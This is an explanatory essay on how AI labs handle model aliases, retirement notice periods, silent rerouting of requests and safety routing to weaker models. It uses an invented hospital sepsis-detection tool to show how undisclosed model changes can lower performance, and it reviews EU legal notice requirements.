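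Two weeks is long enough to rerun a set of saved cases if the new model is already available. But according to Google's release notes, gemini-3.5-flash came out on 19 May 2026 and became the model behind gemini-flash-latest the same day. The notes list no earlier preview, so customers who received the email probably couldn't test the model before their products began to use it.

OpenAI offers dated model names, undated ones such as gpt-5, and some that end in "latest". Its retirement policy sets no notice period for pointing an alias to a different model. Anthropic put release dates in its model names until late 2025, but the models it released in 2026 have names like claude-opus-5-5. An undated name can still refer to one fixed model, as in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which treats claude-opus-4-5 and claude-opus-4-5-20251101 as two names for one model. Customers can't tell from a name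 alone whether it is an alias, so they have to check the lab's documentation.

### A hospital product built on an alias

Suppose a company sells hospitals a tool that reads doctors' notes and flags patients who may have sepsis, and the tool sends each note to the model alias gemini-flash-latest. In April 2026 the company tests it on 200 past patients with confirmed sepsis, and it flags 170 of them, or 85%. On 19 May Google points the alias to a new model, which is better at most tasks but, in this invented example, less likely to flag sepsis when a note is incomplete. The tool would now flag only 150 of the same 200 patients, or 75%.

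The company has not changed its code, so its records show no update and it has nothing to announce to hospitals. Google's email about the model change may have gone to an engineer who has since left. A hospital with five septic patients a month now misses one more every two months, and it would need about 18 months to detect the decline.

The company could have found the drop on 19 May by rerunning its 200 saved cases. It could then have gone back to the previous model by calling it by its own name, gemini-3-flash-preview, which Google still listed in August. If the tool is a medical device, the company may also have made a significant change without the new application or authorised change control plan that the FDA normally expects. A medical product should therefore use a pinned version whenever the lab offers one.

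### Notice before retirement

A pinned version lasts only until the lab retires the model. The table compares the retirement policies of three labs and of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which resells many companies' models through its Bedrock service. The AWS terms come from AWS's *Model lifecycle* and cover models launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026.

| | Notice before an alias moves | Notice before retirement | Requests after retirement | Policy as of |
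|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None stated; its model list contains no "latest" names | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Fail | 3 December 2026 |
| OpenAI | None stated | At least 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants and image models; sometimes only 2 weeks for previews | Fail | 18 November 2026 |
| Google | 2 weeks | At least 2 weeks for previews; an earliest shutdown date for each stable model | Fail or go to a newer model | Naming rules undated; release notes 25 October 2026 |
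| AWS | None stated | 6 months for most models, 45 days for others | Fail | 14 November 2026 |

OpenAI has a six-month minimum notice period, but allows itself a faster timetable when safety or compliance requires one. On 14 October 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from its API on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice. OpenAI's list doesn't include a reason. The company may have used the exception, or it may have adopted the six-month minimum after the announcement.

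Anthropic now routinely gives customers about the minimum notice before it retires a model. In 2025, it gave Claude Opus 3 customers 189 days' notice, but every retirement date it has announced since December 2025 came with 60 to 62 days. A hospital with five septic patients a month would see ten new cases in that time, far too few to judge a replacement model. It would have to keep a set of old cases with confirmed diagnoses, as Stanford does for its ChatEHR tasks, and run both models on them before Anthropic retires the old one.

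The recommended replacement may do worse on a particular task. In the forum thread *Please don't discontinue Gemini 2.5 Flash* (2026), one developer reported that Gemini 3 Flash scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash on their company's tests, even after they changed the prompts. Another reported the same problem with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Two reports are weak evidence about the models in general, but an upgrade that helps most people can easily make results worse for customers with unusual tasks.

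Retirement dates are harder to track for companies that buy a model through a reseller. Anthropic emails only customers who use the model through its own API, and tells those on cloud platforms to check which dates apply to them. AWS sets its own dates for most models, and these can differ from the developer's. Once AWS has announced a model's retirement, a customer who doesn't use the model for 15 days may lose access early. A hospital supplier that kept an old model only as a fallback could find it unavailable when the new one failed.

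### Requests that go to a different model

When Google withdraws a model, it sometimes keeps the name working and sends the requests to another model. In June 2025 it did this even with a dated name. Nine days after announcing the change, it began sending requests for gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06, a preview from May, to the stable version. In autumn 2026 it also redirected requests for several stable models. The later dates in the table come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's notices.

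| Name in the request | Model that answers | Announced in the release notes | Takes effect | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.5-flash | gemini-3.6-flash | 8 October 2026 | 8 October | None |
| gemini-3.7-flash | gemini-3.8-flash | 8 October 2026 | 8 October | None |
| gemini-2.5-pro | gemini-3.8-flash | 2 November 2026 | 1 December | 29 days |
| gemini-2.5-flash | gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 2 November 2026 | 1 December | 29 days |
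| gemini-4-argon | gemini-4-carbon | 1 December 2026 | 15 December | 14 days |

Google may have emailed customers before some of these announcements, but the published dates were little help for planning. In August, Google's documentation for app developers said gemini-3.5-flash would shut down no earlier than 19 May 2027, but Google began rerouting requests for it seven months before that date. Gemini 3.7 Flash answered requests under its own name for only eight weeks, and Gemini 4 Argon will have done so for nine.

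Google may not regard rerouting as a shutdown, because the customer's software still gets an answer. In its notice about Argon, Google says both models accept requests in the same format, "so existing integrations keep working". The software does keep working, but the new model may give different answers. Google also warns in the notice that Carbon may think for longer on complex tasks, which can make requests slower and more expensive.

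Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026), from a newsletter for app developers, argues that silent rerouting is worse than a shutdown because a shutdown produces an obvious error on the first day. This is probably right for a sepsis tool. If the tool stops, doctors know they have to manage without it, but a rerouted tool may miss more patients without anyone noticing.

But a sudden failure can also do serious damage. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, customers describe applications going completely offline when the model began returning errors before the earliest shutdown date Google had published. An app that suggests recipes would be better off with a slightly different model than with none. Since the right choice depends on the product, the lab could let each customer choose in advance whether requests to a retired model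 should fail or go to a newer one. At present, what happens depends on which Google service the customer uses. Google tells app developers that the general-use Gemini 2.5 models have shut down on its business platform, but that its ordinary developer API sends requests for 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash to newer models.

### What a pinned version does not fix

A pinned version fixes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The lab can still store those weights at lower precision or change the software and hardware that run the model, as in Anthropic's 2025 serving faults.

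One name may even cover several versions of a model. In *gemini-3.5-flash alias intermittently returns 404*, a developer reports that many requests failed with an error naming an unfamiliar internal model, while others to the same name succeeded. The developer inferred that Google was splitting traffic among several builds and had withdrawn one. The error message makes this plausible, but builds with different names could contain identical weights.

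A lab's system prompt mainly affects people who use the lab's own products, such as Claude Code, since companies that use the API write their own prompts. Safety filters affect both groups. If a lab tightens a filter, a medical tool may refuse questions it used to answer, even though the model hasn't changed.

Labs also withdraw settings that customers use to keep answers consistent. The best known is temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. Anthropic removed it in the October 2026 version of its API, and Google declared it obsolete in July. Customers who used a low temperature to get nearly the same answer in repeated tests now have to ask each question more times to detect a change.

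### Routing for safety

In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that safeguards would send some requests for Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model. Customers can learn from a disclosure at launch that this may happen, but they can't tell which answers came from the weaker model unless the app shows a message or the API response includes the model's name.

A customer who can't see which model answered could easily miss a drop in performance. Suppose a sepsis tool catches 85% of cases with the stronger model and 60% with the weaker one. If 2% of requests go to the weaker model, overall sensitivity falls to 84.5%, a change no hospital could detect. If the safeguard reacts to descriptions of dangerous infections, it might divert 20% of a hospital's requests, and sensitivity would fall to 80%. A hospital that could see which model answered each request would only have to count the diverted requests to find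 the problem.

In September 2025, OpenAI began a similar practice in ChatGPT, sending some messages on sensitive or emotional subjects to a different model from the one the user had chosen. After users complained, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the app would tell them which model was active if they asked. This helps only users who already suspect a switch. A label on each answer would be more useful and would cost OpenAI very little.

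### Business customers and users of the chat apps

People who use a chat app usually get less notice than companies that use the API. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day. After an outcry, it brought the model back for paying users. API customers can use date-stamped versions of GPT-4o until January 2027.

Hong's *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them* reports that Anthropic removed Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its chat app's menu on 15 May 2026. Anthropic kept the model in the API until 30 November. Access can also depend on what a user pays. TechRadar's *Google is changing which models you can access* reports that users on the free and Plus plans were about to lose some Gemini models.

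Labs have reasons to treat the groups differently. A company may need weeks to test a new model in its product, while a person in a chat can notice a bad answer and rephrase the question. But a doctor who uses a chat app to check drug interactions depends on the model as much as a hospital product does, and can't return to a pinned version. Hospitals that allow such use should give staff access through an API or a business product that lets the hospital choose the model.

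### Release notes and status pages

Labs' release notes record planned changes well. Google's notes date launches, retirements, alias changes and new features, so a customer can often match a sudden change in its results to one of these events. But between December 2025 and mid-October 2026, Google's notes record no fault that made a model's answers worse.

In *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Became Dramatically Worse*, the maker of a legal-drafting product complains that the model became practically unusable overnight after Google released its successor. Nobody has confirmed the decline, and there may have been no fault on Google's side. When someone asked for example prompts, the developer could share only sanitised ones because the originals contained confidential material from lawyers' clients. A hospital would have the same difficulty with patient records, so labs need a private way for customers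 to submit evidence.

Labs use status pages mainly to report outages, when requests fail or take too long. Anthropic has also used its page to report quality faults, but a lab can't warn customers about a decline it hasn't yet recognised. It could still post that it is investigating complaints, which would have given Claude Code's users a reason to check their results in March 2026.

### Which notices the law requires

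Most of these notices are voluntary. The companies choose the retirement periods and can change them for later models. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* guarantees at least 12 months on Bedrock for models launched before 7 September 2026, while the terms for newer models vary by model. A customer that needs a firm commitment should put it in the contract.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act, which took effect in August 2025, requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep documentation up to date and make it available to companies that build AI systems on the model. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and must include the release date, the intended tasks, the formats of inputs and outputs, and, where relevant, how the model interacts with other software and hardware. Developers of models that were already on sale when the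 article took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 53 doesn't require the developer to announce a change, give a minimum period of notice before retiring a model, or measure a model's performance after release. A hospital supplier could argue that it can't understand a model's limitations if it doesn't know which model answered its request. On that reading, routing requests to different models without disclosing it would be hard to defend, but the article doesn't mention routing.

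OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models (2025). Signatories commit to updating their documentation when relevant details change, including for new versions of a model, and to keeping old copies for ten years after the model's release. If a company building on the model needs more information to understand its capabilities and limitations, the lab should normally supply it within 14 days. This would help a supplier only if it already suspected a change, because otherwise it would have no reason to ask the lab.

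These rights belong to the company that builds the product. A hospital that buys the finished tool must rely on its supplier, and a chat app user has no right to the documentation. But in Europe, the Digital Content Directive of 2019 requires a company to tell consumers when it changes a digital service beyond what is needed to keep it working as agreed. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the company must give reasonable advance notice and let the consumer end the contract. A chat app subscriber could therefore have a firmer legal right to notice than a hospital has, although it might be difficult to prove that a new model was worse.

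### Reasons for giving little notice

The labs say they retire models mainly to free up capacity. Anthropic retires old models to make room for new ones, and acknowledges that customers then have to switch models and researchers can no longer compare versions. It has promised to preserve the models' weights and hopes to make old models available again. OpenAI may let some customers pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. That could suit a large medical software company that needs a year to validate a replacement, but a small clinic probably couldn't afford it.

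Capacity doesn't explain why a lab would withhold notice of smaller changes. One possible reason is that there are too many of them. Releasebot had collected 163 updates to Google's API by early December 2026, and a list that also included every adjustment to servers and filters would be far longer. Few customers would read it, and those who get used to ignoring trivial notices may also miss an important one.

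Software can read notices that people would ignore. OpenAI already lets a customer's program look up a model's shutdown date. In 2023 it introduced a "system fingerprint", a short code returned with an answer. The code should change when OpenAI changes the setup behind the model. A hospital supplier could have its program rerun the 200 saved cases whenever such a code changed, and alert an engineer only if the results got worse. The lab wouldn't have to decide which changes were important or reveal what they were.

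Security is a better reason for withholding some details. If a lab explained exactly why a safeguard had diverted a request, people seeking dangerous information could reword the request until it passed. But the lab can say that a weaker model answered without saying why. That would still show attackers which attempts had failed, though they can often tell this already from the answer. For most customers, knowing which model answered is probably worth that small additional risk.

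Some customers ignore even clear warnings, and Google's rerouting protects them from a sudden outage. A lab could alert them by making requests to the old model fail for ten minutes one day, then for an hour the following week, with an error message that gives the retirement date. A company that had missed the emails would learn of the retirement while it could still compare the old model with its replacement.
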